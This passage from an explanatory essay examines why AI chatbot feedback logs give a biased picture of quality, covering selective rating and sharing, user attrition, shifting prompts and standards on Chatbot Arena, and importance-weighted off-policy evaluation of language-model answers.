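Much of the research on follow-up messages uses WildChat, including the research that found users don't complain about most failures. The least skilled users in that research complained least, so ordinary users may complain about an even smaller share of failures.

People who stay in WildChat also differ from those who leave it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that users whose early prompts varied more used the service for longer. An increase of 0.1 in the average distance between a person's early prompts, on a scale based on text similarity, was associated with 50 to 80 percent more days of use. This is a correlation, and people with more varied needs may have more reasons to return. Either way, conversations from later in users' histories come disproportionately from people whose early prompts varied more.

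Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, used the Internet Archive to find 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had chosen to share through public links. These conversations averaged 4.6 turns, compared with 1.6 in WildChat, and a moderation tool flagged 2.9 percent of user messages as toxic, compared with about 6 percent in WildChat.

Yan and colleagues argue that shared conversations are more natural because the users did not know that researchers would study them. That is an advantage, but the users decided to share after seeing the answers. In WildChat, users gave permission beforehand, so an answer's quality could not affect whether it entered the collection. Someone might share a conversation because it was brilliant, funny or appalling, while a tenant who got an adequate letter to her landlord has no reason to post it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also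 missing not at random, because what users think of an answer affects whether they rate it.

This makes it hard to compare products using shared conversations. Yan and colleagues used a language model to rate how fully each chatbot met users' goals, and it rated 88 percent of goals as fully met on Claude and 67 percent on Perplexity, an AI search service. But the two could be equally good if Claude's users share their successes while Perplexity's users share searches of every kind. There were also only 946 Claude conversations, compared with 102,740 from ChatGPT.

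### Following everyone who joined

A company can see attrition by following an *entry cohort*, everyone who joined in the same month, and continuing to count those who leave. In the January example, the number of satisfied users per 100 who joined falls from 65 to 39.7 by March, while satisfaction among those who remain rises to 81.8 percent. The company does not know what the 51.5 who left would think of the assistant now, so satisfaction for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 39.7 to 91.2 percent.

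The company could also compare cohorts in their first month, before many users have left. In the example where new users join every month, the first-month figure stays at 65 percent until the engineers improve the assistant, then rises to 75. Later cohorts may contain different kinds of people, as they did at Bing Copilot, so the company would need to compare new users who arrived with similar requests.

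Weighting can restore the original mix if the company can use first-month data to identify each user's group. In February, each remaining poorly served user would count 2.5 times (1 / 0.4) and each remaining well-served user about 1.1 times (1 / 0.9), which brings the average back to 65 percent. This assumes that, within each group, users who left would have judged later answers the same way as those who stayed. Users who left after a single prompt are also hard to classify because they provide very little data.

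Following cohorts is meant to keep changes in who is counted from looking like changes in behavior, but pooling the cohorts can bring the problem back. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) tracked staff who used an assistant to search patient records. Across all cohorts, 59.8 percent used it again one month after their first month, and 45.9 percent did so after six. But the one-month figure covers 753 people and the six-month figure only 342, because the rest had started too recently. One-month return rates ranged from 40.3 to 81.1 percent between cohorts, so the change in who was counted could account for much of the apparent decline or conceal a steeper one.

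It can also be hard to tell when someone has left. *State of AI* (2026) tracks users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, from the month they first used each model. Most cohorts shrank quickly, although a few early ones lasted. Some cohorts that started with DeepSeek models shrank and then grew again. The one that first used DeepSeek R1 in April 2025 rebounded around the third month. A company that counted people as lost after one inactive month would have been wrong about many of them.

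### Asking people who left

A company that has its users' email addresses can survey a random sample of those who have stopped using its assistant. If 30 percent of the leavers in the January example answered, the share of the cohort with unknown opinions would fall from 51.5 to about 36 percent, apart from sampling error. The company could also ask which tasks people had tried and what they use now, which it can't learn from the log. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in the June edition of its Economic Index that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, and reported early findings from a survey it had launched in April. Such a survey helps with attrition only if it includes people who no longer use Claude.

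Asking former users what went wrong depends on their memory, which is a weakness. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users how AI agents had failed them. Without prompts, participants often forgot whole categories of failure, and descriptions of specific situations helped them remember. They also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. Someone who left months ago may remember only that the assistant was "not very good", so a company should ask soon after users leave and describe particular failures to them.

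Keen users are also more likely to respond. In the British trial, about 70 percent of the 1,000 Copilot licenses went to volunteers and about 30 percent to staff chosen at random. The department asked everyone with a license to fill in a diary, even if they had not used Copilot. Volunteers supplied 82 percent of the 300 usable diaries, which implies that roughly 35 percent of the volunteers responded but only about 18 percent of the staff chosen at random. Among respondents, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the department did not weight the results. That comparison leaves out the people who never returned a diary.

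### Finding tasks outside the log

To learn about abandoned tasks, a company needs a list of tasks from outside its own log. It could ask a random sample of people to record everything they worked on for a week, with or without the assistant, and then test the assistant on some of those tasks. In the spreadsheet example, the records would show that half of the work involves spreadsheets, and the tests would show a success rate of 60 percent instead of 78.

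Official lists of occupational tasks are an easier starting point. Anthropic matches Claude conversations to O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and has found that about 49 percent of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. In the remaining jobs, more than three-quarters of the listed tasks have not appeared in its samples. Some of these tasks require physical work. Nobody may have thought of using Claude for some of the others, and people may have tried it for some and given up. Engineers could test Claude on the missing tasks that can be done on a computer, although they could not learn from the database how often people want help with each.

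The British evaluators did something similar on a small scale by setting tasks themselves. Data analysis accounted for only 48 of the 1,424 Copilot uses people recorded in their diaries, but they were satisfied at least 74 percent of the time. The evaluators then watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reported that those with Copilot took longer on the Excel analysis and were less accurate.

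Eleven sessions across four kinds of task are far too few to measure the difference between the diaries and the sessions, and people may also have been satisfied with analyses that contained mistakes. But selection would produce such a difference, because the diaries covered only analyses for which someone had chosen to use Copilot, presumably expecting it to work, while the evaluators chose the tasks in the sessions.

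## How users' prompts and standards change

Even if no user ever left or dropped a task, feedback from January could be a poor guide to June, because five months of reading the assistant's answers affects how people phrase requests and what they will accept.

The tenant's second rating depends partly on the first letter the assistant wrote for her. That letter got the notice period wrong, so the next time she pasted in the clause from her lease, and the assistant wrote a better letter. But she had also started checking every date, and she gave the better letter a thumbs-down for a slip she would once have missed.

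In the notation used so far, this makes a loop:

1. The deployed model gives an answer M, and the user learns from it what to expect.
2. That experience changes the hidden user state U, which includes habits of phrasing and the standard for a good answer.
3. The new U shapes the next prompt X, and through it the next answer. It also shapes the user's satisfaction Y with that answer.
4. The company trains a new model on the recorded ratings F.
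5. The new model's answers change U again.

Competitors' models also change U, and the company's log contains nothing about them.

### Adjusting for past behavior

An analyst who compares two models usually tries to compare similar users, such as those who write equally detailed prompts. This works if the users' prompts already differed in detail before they used the models. But if the models caused the difference, matching users on detail removes part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure.

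Imagine that a company gives a random half of its users a new model for three months, and that the new model's better answers encourage people to write more detailed prompts:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that are detailed | 20% | 60% |
| Satisfaction with answers to plain prompts | 50% | 60% |
| Satisfaction with answers to detailed prompts | 60% | 80% |
| Overall satisfaction | 52% | 72% |

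The new model raises satisfaction by 20 points. With the old mix of prompts, it would have satisfied users 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64 percent of the time, a gain of 12 points. The other 8 points come from users changing how they ask, and adjusting for prompt detail leaves them out. The 12-point figure is a fair estimate of the gain on the first day, before anyone has adapted, but it is too low by the third month.

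If users choose their own model, leaving prompts out of the analysis is also risky. People who write detailed prompts may be more likely to switch to the stronger model, so prompt detail is both a result of the earlier model and a cause of the next choice. Adjusting for prompt detail removes part of the earlier model's effect, but the comparison is confounded without that adjustment. Inverse-probability weighting can avoid both problems. It weights users according to how likely they were, given their history, to choose the model they chose. However, the log would have to record everything that influenced both the choice and the user's satisfaction.

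### Prompts written for the old model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much of a new model's benefit depends on new prompts. They randomly assigned people to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts. The 1,893 people in the analysis each had at least ten tries at reproducing a target image, with a bonus for the best results. Software scored how closely each image matched the target, so changes in human standards could not affect the result.

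People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer, and their images were closer to the target. The researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. These are the gains in similarity over DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by DALL-E 2 users | – | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

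The new model had a modest advantage of 0.19 standard deviations, and only about half of it appeared with old prompts. The other half came from new prompts, and the estimate for it is fairly imprecise (p = 0.024). The experiment also covered a single session with images, so the split could be quite different for months of text conversations.

Rerunning stored prompts can underestimate a new model, because users wrote those prompts for the old one. Having a language model update the prompts may not help. When GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 shrank by 58 percent, partly because GPT-4 added details nobody had asked for.

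People seem to settle quickly into habits of phrasing with a chat assistant. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* analyzed the opening prompts of about 140,000 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users, separating the task from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you help me". Among the more committed users, the number of different tasks grew steadily, but the number of different wordings soon leveled off. According to the fitted curves, a user had tried about four kinds of task and two kinds of wording after five conversations, and about 14 kinds of task and three or four kinds of wording after twenty. Users did not converge on a common style.

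Users also tended to repeat their early wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. The researchers interpret this as an effect of early use, though they make no firm causal claim. Their statistical model allows each user a different baseline tendency, but whether someone wrote "please" early on is fixed for each person, so the model can't really separate a habit formed in those conversations from lifelong politeness.

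A new model seems to disrupt these habits. In the study, 246 people had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their last few GPT-3.5 prompts were worded much alike, but their first GPT-4 prompts differed from these about as much as a newcomer's early prompts differ from one another. These people chose to switch, and the study did not compare them with people who stayed on GPT-3.5 over the same months, so some of the change might have happened anyway. If the effect is real, companies will have trouble comparing ratings from before and after a release, because that is when users change their prompts most.

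Findings are mixed on how the range of people's requests changes over time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, report that less active WildChat users made a wider range of requests over time, unlike the Bing Copilot users described earlier. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which analyzed histories donated by 300 ChatGPT users, found that people raised more varied topics and revealed more kinds of personal data over time. When people reveal more about themselves, part of the hidden state U becomes visible in the prompt, so the same rating comes with more context than before.

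Prompts have also changed across the user population. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The 2025 prompts contained fewer polite phrases. The share that left the requested action unstated, such as a pasted landlord's email with no instructions, rose by 14.9 percentage points. The 2025 sample also had more follow-up messages, which can rely on what came before, but that could explain at most 4.5 of the 14.9 points. Because the two samples contain different people, they don't show whether individuals changed or newcomers brought new habits.

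### Harsher votes on unchanged models

To find out whether standards change, researchers need people to judge the same product repeatedly without knowing what it is. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses such judgments from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The paper analyzes 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The models were either dated versions that vendors offer as fixed or models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behavior) are public.

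Their account of a vote uses an acceptance threshold. If a voter sees two answers of perceived quality q₁ and q₂ and has a threshold τ, then

the vote is "both are bad" if max(q₁, q₂) < τ.

Suppose a voter chooses "both are bad" when both answers fall below a quality threshold, and otherwise prefers the better answer, apart from ties. If two letters have quality 6 and 4, the first wins when the threshold is 5, but the voter chooses "both are bad" when the threshold is 7, although the first letter is better in both cases.

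Voters can choose "both are bad" more often for the same pair of models because they raise their standards or because they read more closely and spot more flaws. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier in both cases, and the votes alone can't show which change occurred. Voters may also choose it more often because the answers get worse, for instance when people ask harder questions.

The researchers gave each pair of models its own baseline and estimated how votes on that pair changed over time. The changes below are in percentage points a month:

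| | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of votes with a winner | +0.13 | 0.00 |

A rise of 1.71 points a month is large relative to the average share of "both are bad" votes, which was 17.1 percent. Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, and the long-run trend comes from joining many overlapping periods. But the rise also appears in a simple count of the fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every one of these pairs, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

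The ranking of models was much steadier than the rate of "both are bad" votes, which rose by about 14 points over the 2024 period. When voters chose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of that period as at the start, with an uncertainty of about 1.9 points either way on the change. In 2023 the stronger model's share fell, but that estimate comes from relatively few votes on a small set of early models.

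Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78 percent against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" votes were 19.4 percent of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024. A company whose own ratings changed this little might think that its models had not improved.

### Who became harsher

Arena's visitors changed over the period, so the researchers also compared voters with themselves. They checked other explanations by adding controls for the prompts and by restricting the data:

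| Comparison, always within the same pair of models | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Controlling for language, code, math and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Easy English requests with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between updates to the voting page | 1.03 |
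| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter, same pair of models | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The check on answer length matters because a vendor can change a model's hidden instructions or output limits without changing the version, and this would often alter how much the model writes. Analyzing the periods between updates to the voting page separately removes any sudden jump caused by a redesign. The rise remained in every case.

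Voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, possibly because they had already used better models elsewhere. So a company that replaced its raters every month might still see ratings become harsher.

The study also illustrates the adjustment problem. Among voters followed for at least a month, the trend was 1.90 points, but it fell to 1.50 when the researchers controlled for how many votes each person had already cast. If voting on Arena teaches people to spot flaws, earlier votes are one way standards rise, and the control removes that effect. The 1.50 figure estimates how much harsher people became apart from their experience on the site, while 1.90 is closer to what a company would see in its own ratings. Controlling for conversation length raises a similar problem, since a bad answer can prompt a follow-up.

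Seeing one strong model did not make people harsher on the next vote. Arena chooses which models each voter sees, so this is a fairly good test. Chen and colleagues think standards rise gradually as people get used to better AI. The evidence for that is indirect, because the log contains no record of what voters used elsewhere. The average strength of Arena's models also rose almost in a straight line over the period, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that grew steadily.

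### Other explanations for the rise

The most serious doubt concerns the prompts, because the public log doesn't include their text, only labels for features such as language and difficulty. Together with conversation length, these features explain 2 percent of the variation in votes on a given pair, so controlling for them might miss most of any increase in difficulty. The researchers calculated that if the missing features were as closely linked to the trend as the recorded ones, all the features together would need to explain about 23 percent of the variation to cancel the rise. That would be difficult because single votes are noisy, but the calculation relies on an assumption about features nobody measured.

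The ranking could stay steady even if questions got harder, because harder questions can make both models fail more often without changing which one is better. Comparing votes from the same people doesn't rule out harder questions either, since a person may ask them after months of practice. The best check would use identical prompts. For prompts that recur often on the site, the trend was 1.61 points a month, but the standard error was 0.96, so the true trend could be zero.

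The log also identifies voters by network address, so an office or a household can look like one voter, and a person with a new phone can look like a new voter. Some of the apparent change within the same voter may therefore be a change in who was voting from that address.

Voting is also optional, so the response rates r+ and r− matter here too. Someone who dislikes both answers can vote or close the page. If dissatisfied visitors became about two-thirds more likely to vote, relative to the others, that alone could explain the whole rise from 15.5 to 23.3 percent for the fourteen long-running pairs. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but a log of votes can't rule it out.

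The data end in August 2024, and the trend can't continue at that pace, because at about 21 points a year every vote would be "both are bad" within roughly four years. Arena had collected more than 5.5 million text votes by 2026, according to AI Engineer (2026), so researchers could look for a slowdown, but they would have to allow for changes to the site. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a newer interface in which a user can continue after voting, and both of the next models receive the winning answer as context. Earlier answers then affect later votes directly, as well as through the user's expectations.

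### Frozen reference models

Chen and colleagues propose using unchanged models to measure the drift and subtract it. They tested this on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes using only pairs that excluded that model, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. Afterward, three still did, and one appeared to be getting better.

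A company could do the same by continuing to give an old model to a small random share of its users. If the current product's approval stays at 80 percent from January to December while the old model's falls from 75 to 68, then

adjusted change = change for the product − change for the reference = 0 − (−7) = 7 points.

The product has improved by about 7 points by January's standard, but its users are no more satisfied than before, so the company needs both figures. The correction is especially important for training data, because a reward model trained on ratings from both months could otherwise learn that January's answers were as good as December's.

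The method assumes that the drift is about the same for the reference and the product. The Arena test supports this for the models it covered, but it doesn't show that changing standards caused the drift, since harder prompts would also affect many models at once. An old model could also lose approval because people now write prompts with newer models in mind. In the image experiment, DALL-E 2 did no worse with prompts written for DALL-E 3, but terse requests to a chat assistant might be different.

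Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which people repeatedly judge the same saved prompts and answers. This keeps the questions from getting harder, but the raters would be judging answers to other people's requests, which they don't have to use themselves. For example, a tenant can judge whether a stranger's letter to a landlord looks good without having to send it.

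## Why low-variety answers limit what logs can show

Before a company releases a new model, it wants to estimate from its existing log how satisfied users would be. Suppose the problems described so far were solved, so that every user left an honest rating and nobody quit or changed their habits. The log would still contain ratings only of the old model's answers. How much the company can learn about the new model therefore depends on how often the old model gave the answers that the new one would give.

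### Reweighting an old log

Suppose the old model answers requests for help with a landlord by writing a firm letter 20 percent of the time and a polite one 80 percent of the time. Firm letters satisfy 70 percent of tenants and polite ones 50 percent, so the average is 54 percent. The new model would write firm letters 60 percent of the time. An analyst can estimate its satisfaction rate without releasing it, by counting each firm letter in the log three times (60/20) and each polite letter half a time (40/80):

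0.2 × 3 × 70% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 50% = 62%.

Each multiplier is an *importance weight*, the probability of a logged answer under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. Write π for the new policy, π₀ for the logging policy and y(X, M) for the share of users who would be satisfied with answer M to prompt X. The new policy's average satisfaction is

V(π) = average over X of Σ π(M | X) y(X, M),

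where the sum runs over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(M | X) changes nothing:

V(π) = average over X of Σ π₀(M | X) × [π(M | X) / π₀(M | X)] × y(X, M).

This is now an average over the old model's answers, which are the ones in the log. With n logged conversations, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ wᵢ Yᵢ, where wᵢ = π(Mᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Mᵢ | Xᵢ).

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) uses this estimate to learn from logs. The analyst doesn't need to know the hidden user state U, because the model draws its answer from the prompt alone. But the estimate requires overlap, and it corrects only for the choice of answers, not for who leaves a rating.

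### Five hundred small ratios

Two kinds of letter are easy to reweight, but a language model chooses among an enormous number of texts. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens m₁, m₂ and so on:

π(M | X) = π(m₁ | X) × π(m₂ | X, m₁) × π(m₃ | X, m₁, m₂) × …

The importance weight of a 500-token letter is a product of 500 ratios, and its logarithm is the sum of 500 log-ratios. If the average log-ratio is 0.02, meaning that the new model gives each token a probability about 2 percent higher on average than the old model did, the letter's weight is e^(0.02 × 500) = e^10, or about 22,000. If the average is −0.02, the weight is about 1/22,000.

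Weights this uneven waste most of the log, because a few answers dominate the estimate. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted ratings that would give the same precision. As an illustration, suppose the log-ratios of different tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The log of the weight then roughly follows a bell curve with variance s² = 0.01 × length, and n ratings are worth about n × e^(−s²):

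| Length of the answer in tokens | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median weight | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| What 10,000 ratings are worth | 6,100 | 1,350 | 67 | less than 1 |

These figures are only a guide, because real log-ratios are not independent. But they show why a method that works for choosing one of a few dozen news stories can fail on a page of text, even when the two models are very similar.

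### Zeros, tiny probabilities and paraphrases

**Exact zeros** come from the sampling settings. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, describe the common practice of truncation, in which the sampler keeps a set of likely tokens at each step, discards the others and rescales:

new probability = old probability / total probability of the tokens kept, or 0 for a discarded token.

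Nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. If the old model would start a letter with "Dear" 70 percent of the time, "To" 22 percent, "Hi" 5 percent and "Hello" 3 percent, the sampler keeps only "Dear" and "To", so no logged letter begins with "Hi". If the new model would begin 10 percent of its letters with "Hi", even an unlimited log of the old model's letters would leave the new model's satisfaction rate uncertain within a range of 10 percentage points.

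Small differences at each token also add up over a whole answer. If the new model has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of producing a token that the old sampler would have discarded, 39 percent of its 500-token answers contain at least one such token. At 1 percent, more than 99 percent of them do.

Truncation can also distort the weights of answers that are in the log. If the discarded tokens had 2 percent of the probability at each step, dividing by the old model's untruncated probabilities makes the weight of a 500-token answer about 24,000 times too large. The company therefore needs to know both the model and the exact settings that produced each answer.

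**Tiny probabilities** technically satisfy the overlap condition but make the estimate useless. In the earlier example, the new model's own 500-token answers have an average log-ratio of 0.02. Under the same bell-curve approximation, a typical answer from the old model has a weight of 1/22,000, and half of the new model's answers would be of a kind that the old model produces only about four times in a million. A log of 10,000 answers will probably contain none of them, so the estimate will be near zero. If one does appear and the user liked it, that answer alone adds about 220 percentage points to the estimate.

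Swaminathan and Joachims limit such jumps by *clipping*, which lowers every weight above a maximum to that maximum. This makes the estimate steadier but biased. In this example, clipping at 100 would keep only about a sixth of the total weight, so even with unlimited data, the estimate would be about 13 percent if the true satisfaction rate were 80 percent. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 percent, but a handful of conversations may still determine it.

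**Paraphrases** are a milder problem. Suppose the old model always writes "Please return my deposit within 14 days" and the new one always writes "I ask that you return my deposit within 14 days". The texts never match, so the weights are all zero, although tenants would presumably like both equally. If satisfaction depends only on an answer's content C, the analyst can replace the probability of the exact text with the probability of the content:

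w = π(C | X) / π₀(C | X).

Here that weight is 1, so the old ratings apply to the new model unchanged. But someone has to decide which differences don't matter. A rule that treats firm and polite letters as the same because both ask for the deposit would hide the difference tenants care about.

### How much training narrows answers

To make an assistant, companies first train a *base model* to continue text from a large collection of documents. They then use *post-training* to teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Several studies find that post-training also makes answers less varied.

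Yang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which describes how spread out a model's answers are. For a single choice with probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one option is certain. From the total entropy H of an answer with N tokens they calculate a branching factor,

B = e^(H/N).

A model has a branching factor of 4 if it chooses evenly among four tokens at every step, and 1 if it always writes the same text. The researchers sampled 50 answers per prompt from base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama models, on tasks such as exam questions, news articles and stories. Post-training made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall. At the beginning of an answer, it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2.

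The narrow start matters because the opening affects the rest of the answer. A letter that begins "I hope this message finds you well" is unlikely to end with a threat of legal action. In one experiment, a small post-trained model supplied a few words wherever a large base model's predictions were uncertain, mostly near the start, and the base model's branching factor fell as well.

Sampling settings can affect variety as much as training does. On exam questions, with a lower *temperature* (which makes likely tokens even more likely), the branching factors were 1.31 for the 70-billion-parameter base model and 1.28 for its post-trained version. Raising the temperature can reduce accuracy, at least for smaller models. Moving from the default settings to a higher temperature without truncation lowered the post-trained 70-billion model's accuracy only from 78.5 to 75.9 percent, but an 8-billion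 model's fell from 63 to 50.5 percent.

A model with a low branching factor can still produce many different texts. At 1.2 options per token, a 500-token answer has about 10^39 plausible wordings. Researchers have to compare whole answers to learn whether the content varies.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, did this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For each of 790 questions, Liu sampled ten answers and grouped similar ones into clusters. For 40 percent of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster. On the first 200 questions, the same measurement gave very different results for different models:

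| Model | Questions with a single cluster | Average clusters per ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | 5.5% | 7.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, post-trained | 4.0% | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 1.0% | 7.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B, post-trained | 0.5% | 9.3 |

The two Qwen models are the clearest evidence that post-training can narrow answers, since they share the same pretraining and Liu ran both at the same numerical precision. Tulu-3's base model, however, had no single-cluster questions and averaged 9.5 clusters, so post-training barely changed its variety on this measure. How much a model narrows evidently depends on how its makers train it.

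However, the clusters only roughly reflect meaning. The main method merges two answers if they share enough pairs of adjacent letters, and Liu capped answers at 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, raising the cap to 200 tokens lowered the single-cluster share from 32 to 8 percent. In one check, Liu reports that the share rises from 28 to 55 percent as the threshold for merging becomes stricter, which is impossible because a stricter threshold can only split clusters. Either the thresholds or the shares must be mislabeled, so the 40 percent figure is less certain than it looks.

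Liu also clustered answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. By this measure, the answers to 79 percent of the 790 questions formed a single cluster. On 322 questions, the wording varied but the meaning apparently did not. A log of such answers looks varied but has no overlap with the answers of a model that would say something else.

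The results for Mistral-7B complicate the counterexample. It scored 1.0 percent on letter overlap, but on a sample of 50 questions its single-cluster share was 78 percent with one embedding model and 92 percent with another. Liu tested Tulu-3 only on letter overlap, so its answers may also have varied more in wording than in content. The embedding results are not very reliable either, because the two models hardly agreed on which questions had more clusters (a correlation of 0.033). This suggests that at least one of them measures something other than meaning, although Liu treats the low correlation as independent confirmation.

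Researchers also disagree about which part of post-training narrows answers most. Liu blames direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the Zephyr models, the single-cluster share rose from 0 to 1.5 percent after training on example answers and to 4 percent after DPO. Yang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the branching factors of two OLMo-2 models writing stories. Training on example answers lowered the branching factor more in the smaller model (42 percent, against 21 percent for DPO), but DPO lowered it more in the larger model (26 percent, against 15 percent for training on examples). In a separate family of models, training on examples narrowed answers most.

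*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why training on rewards could narrow a model's answers. During this training, the model samples its own answers, so it mostly samples tokens to which it already gives high probability. When an answer earns a reward, training makes its tokens more likely. If the model represents different contexts similarly, as two small models did, those tokens also become more likely in other contexts.

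All of Liu's models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the answers of today's leading assistants could be more or less varied. But the effect on a log can be calculated for any amount of variety. Suppose an assistant writes a firm letter once in 1,000 requests, and users rate 0.6 percent of answers, as Google's developers did with Cider Chat. The company would need about 1.7 million requests for letters to collect ten ratings of firm ones.

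### Learning from logs with little randomness

Some systems always give their most probable answer. Researchers have learned more from the logs of these systems than the theory of importance weighting would suggest.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested how much randomness their method needs. The task was to decide which of four topics applied to a news article, so there were only 16 possible answers. They trained a simple system on 5 percent of the data and let it pick topics at random according to its own probabilities. The log recorded how many of the four decisions were wrong but not which ones. A new system trained on this log averaged 1.00 mistakes per article, compared with 1.46 for the old one.

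They then made the logging system progressively less random by sharpening its probabilities, which works like lowering a language model's temperature. The new system kept beating the old one as long as a little randomness remained, typically by a larger margin when there was more. Once they had sharpened the probabilities by a factor of 16, the new system only learned to copy the old one's most probable answers.

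The failure was harmless because the method's scale gives unseen answers the worst possible score, whereas the scale in the example from Sachdeva and colleagues counted missing outcomes as perfect. The method also penalizes candidates whose estimates vary a lot, which keeps the new system close to what the log covers. A company that used this method would be unlikely to release a much worse system, but it would never discover that tenants prefer firm letters if the log had none.

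Machine translation is closer to what an assistant does. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, note that commercial translation systems avoid risk by showing only the most probable translation. They simulated the resulting log by translating 122,000 German sentences from TED talks into English with a system trained largely on parliamentary proceedings and web text. In place of user ratings, they scored each translation with BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to a human translation.

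Every logged translation has a probability of 1 under such a system, so the importance weight is just the new system's probability of giving the same translation. A training method that maximizes the weighted score can therefore raise it by making every logged translation certain, including the bad ones. To prevent this, Lawrence and colleagues divided the weights by their sum, so that raising one lowered the others. The new system could still concentrate on the few best translations and ignore the rest, so they also trained a second model to predict scores for unseen translations and rewarded the new system for giving those translations probabilities in line with the predictions.

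The table shows the gains in BLEU for the TED talks and for a second task, translating French news:

| | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 22.8 | 25.3 |
| Gain with normalized weights | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Gain with predicted scores added | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| Gain with predicted scores, tuned to reduce noise | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Gain from training on the human translations | +2.8 | +2.8 |

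Using a log without any randomness, the best method achieved about 70 percent of the possible gain on TED talks and 40 percent on news. In a repeat of the TED experiment with randomly sampled translations, the best gain was hardly larger, at +2.1.

Lawrence and colleagues think that the variety of the input sentences made up for the lack of randomness. A German phrase appears in many sentences, and the old system translates it differently depending on the words around it, so the log contains several translations and several scores for each phrase. The predicted scores helped by extending what the new system learned to translations outside the log.

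Several features of the experiment made this easier than it would be for an assistant. The translation system had only 12 to 14 adjustable weights to learn from tens of thousands of scored sentences. Every translation received a score. The researchers also decided when to stop training by checking the system's output against human translations, and a company has no reference answers for most conversations.

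Relying on varied inputs is riskier with real users because of confounding. In the simulation, a translation's score depended only on the text, but people who write different prompts to an assistant may also judge its answers differently.

The same study shows that it can be easier to improve a system than to measure how good it is. The researchers used 10,000 randomly sampled translations to estimate the score of the system trained on human translations. For TED talks, their three estimates were between 4 and 8 points too high, although that system was less than 3 points better than the original. For news, the estimates ranged from 7.8 points too low to 6.6 points too high, and the closest was about 1 point too high. Errors of this size could easily mislead a company deciding whether to release a model.

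### Using the randomness in clicks

A website that always shows the same list can still learn something, because visitors don't always click the same item. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, replace the probability that the system shows a list with the probability that a user clicks an item:

weight = chance of a click on the item under the new ranking / chance under the old ranking.

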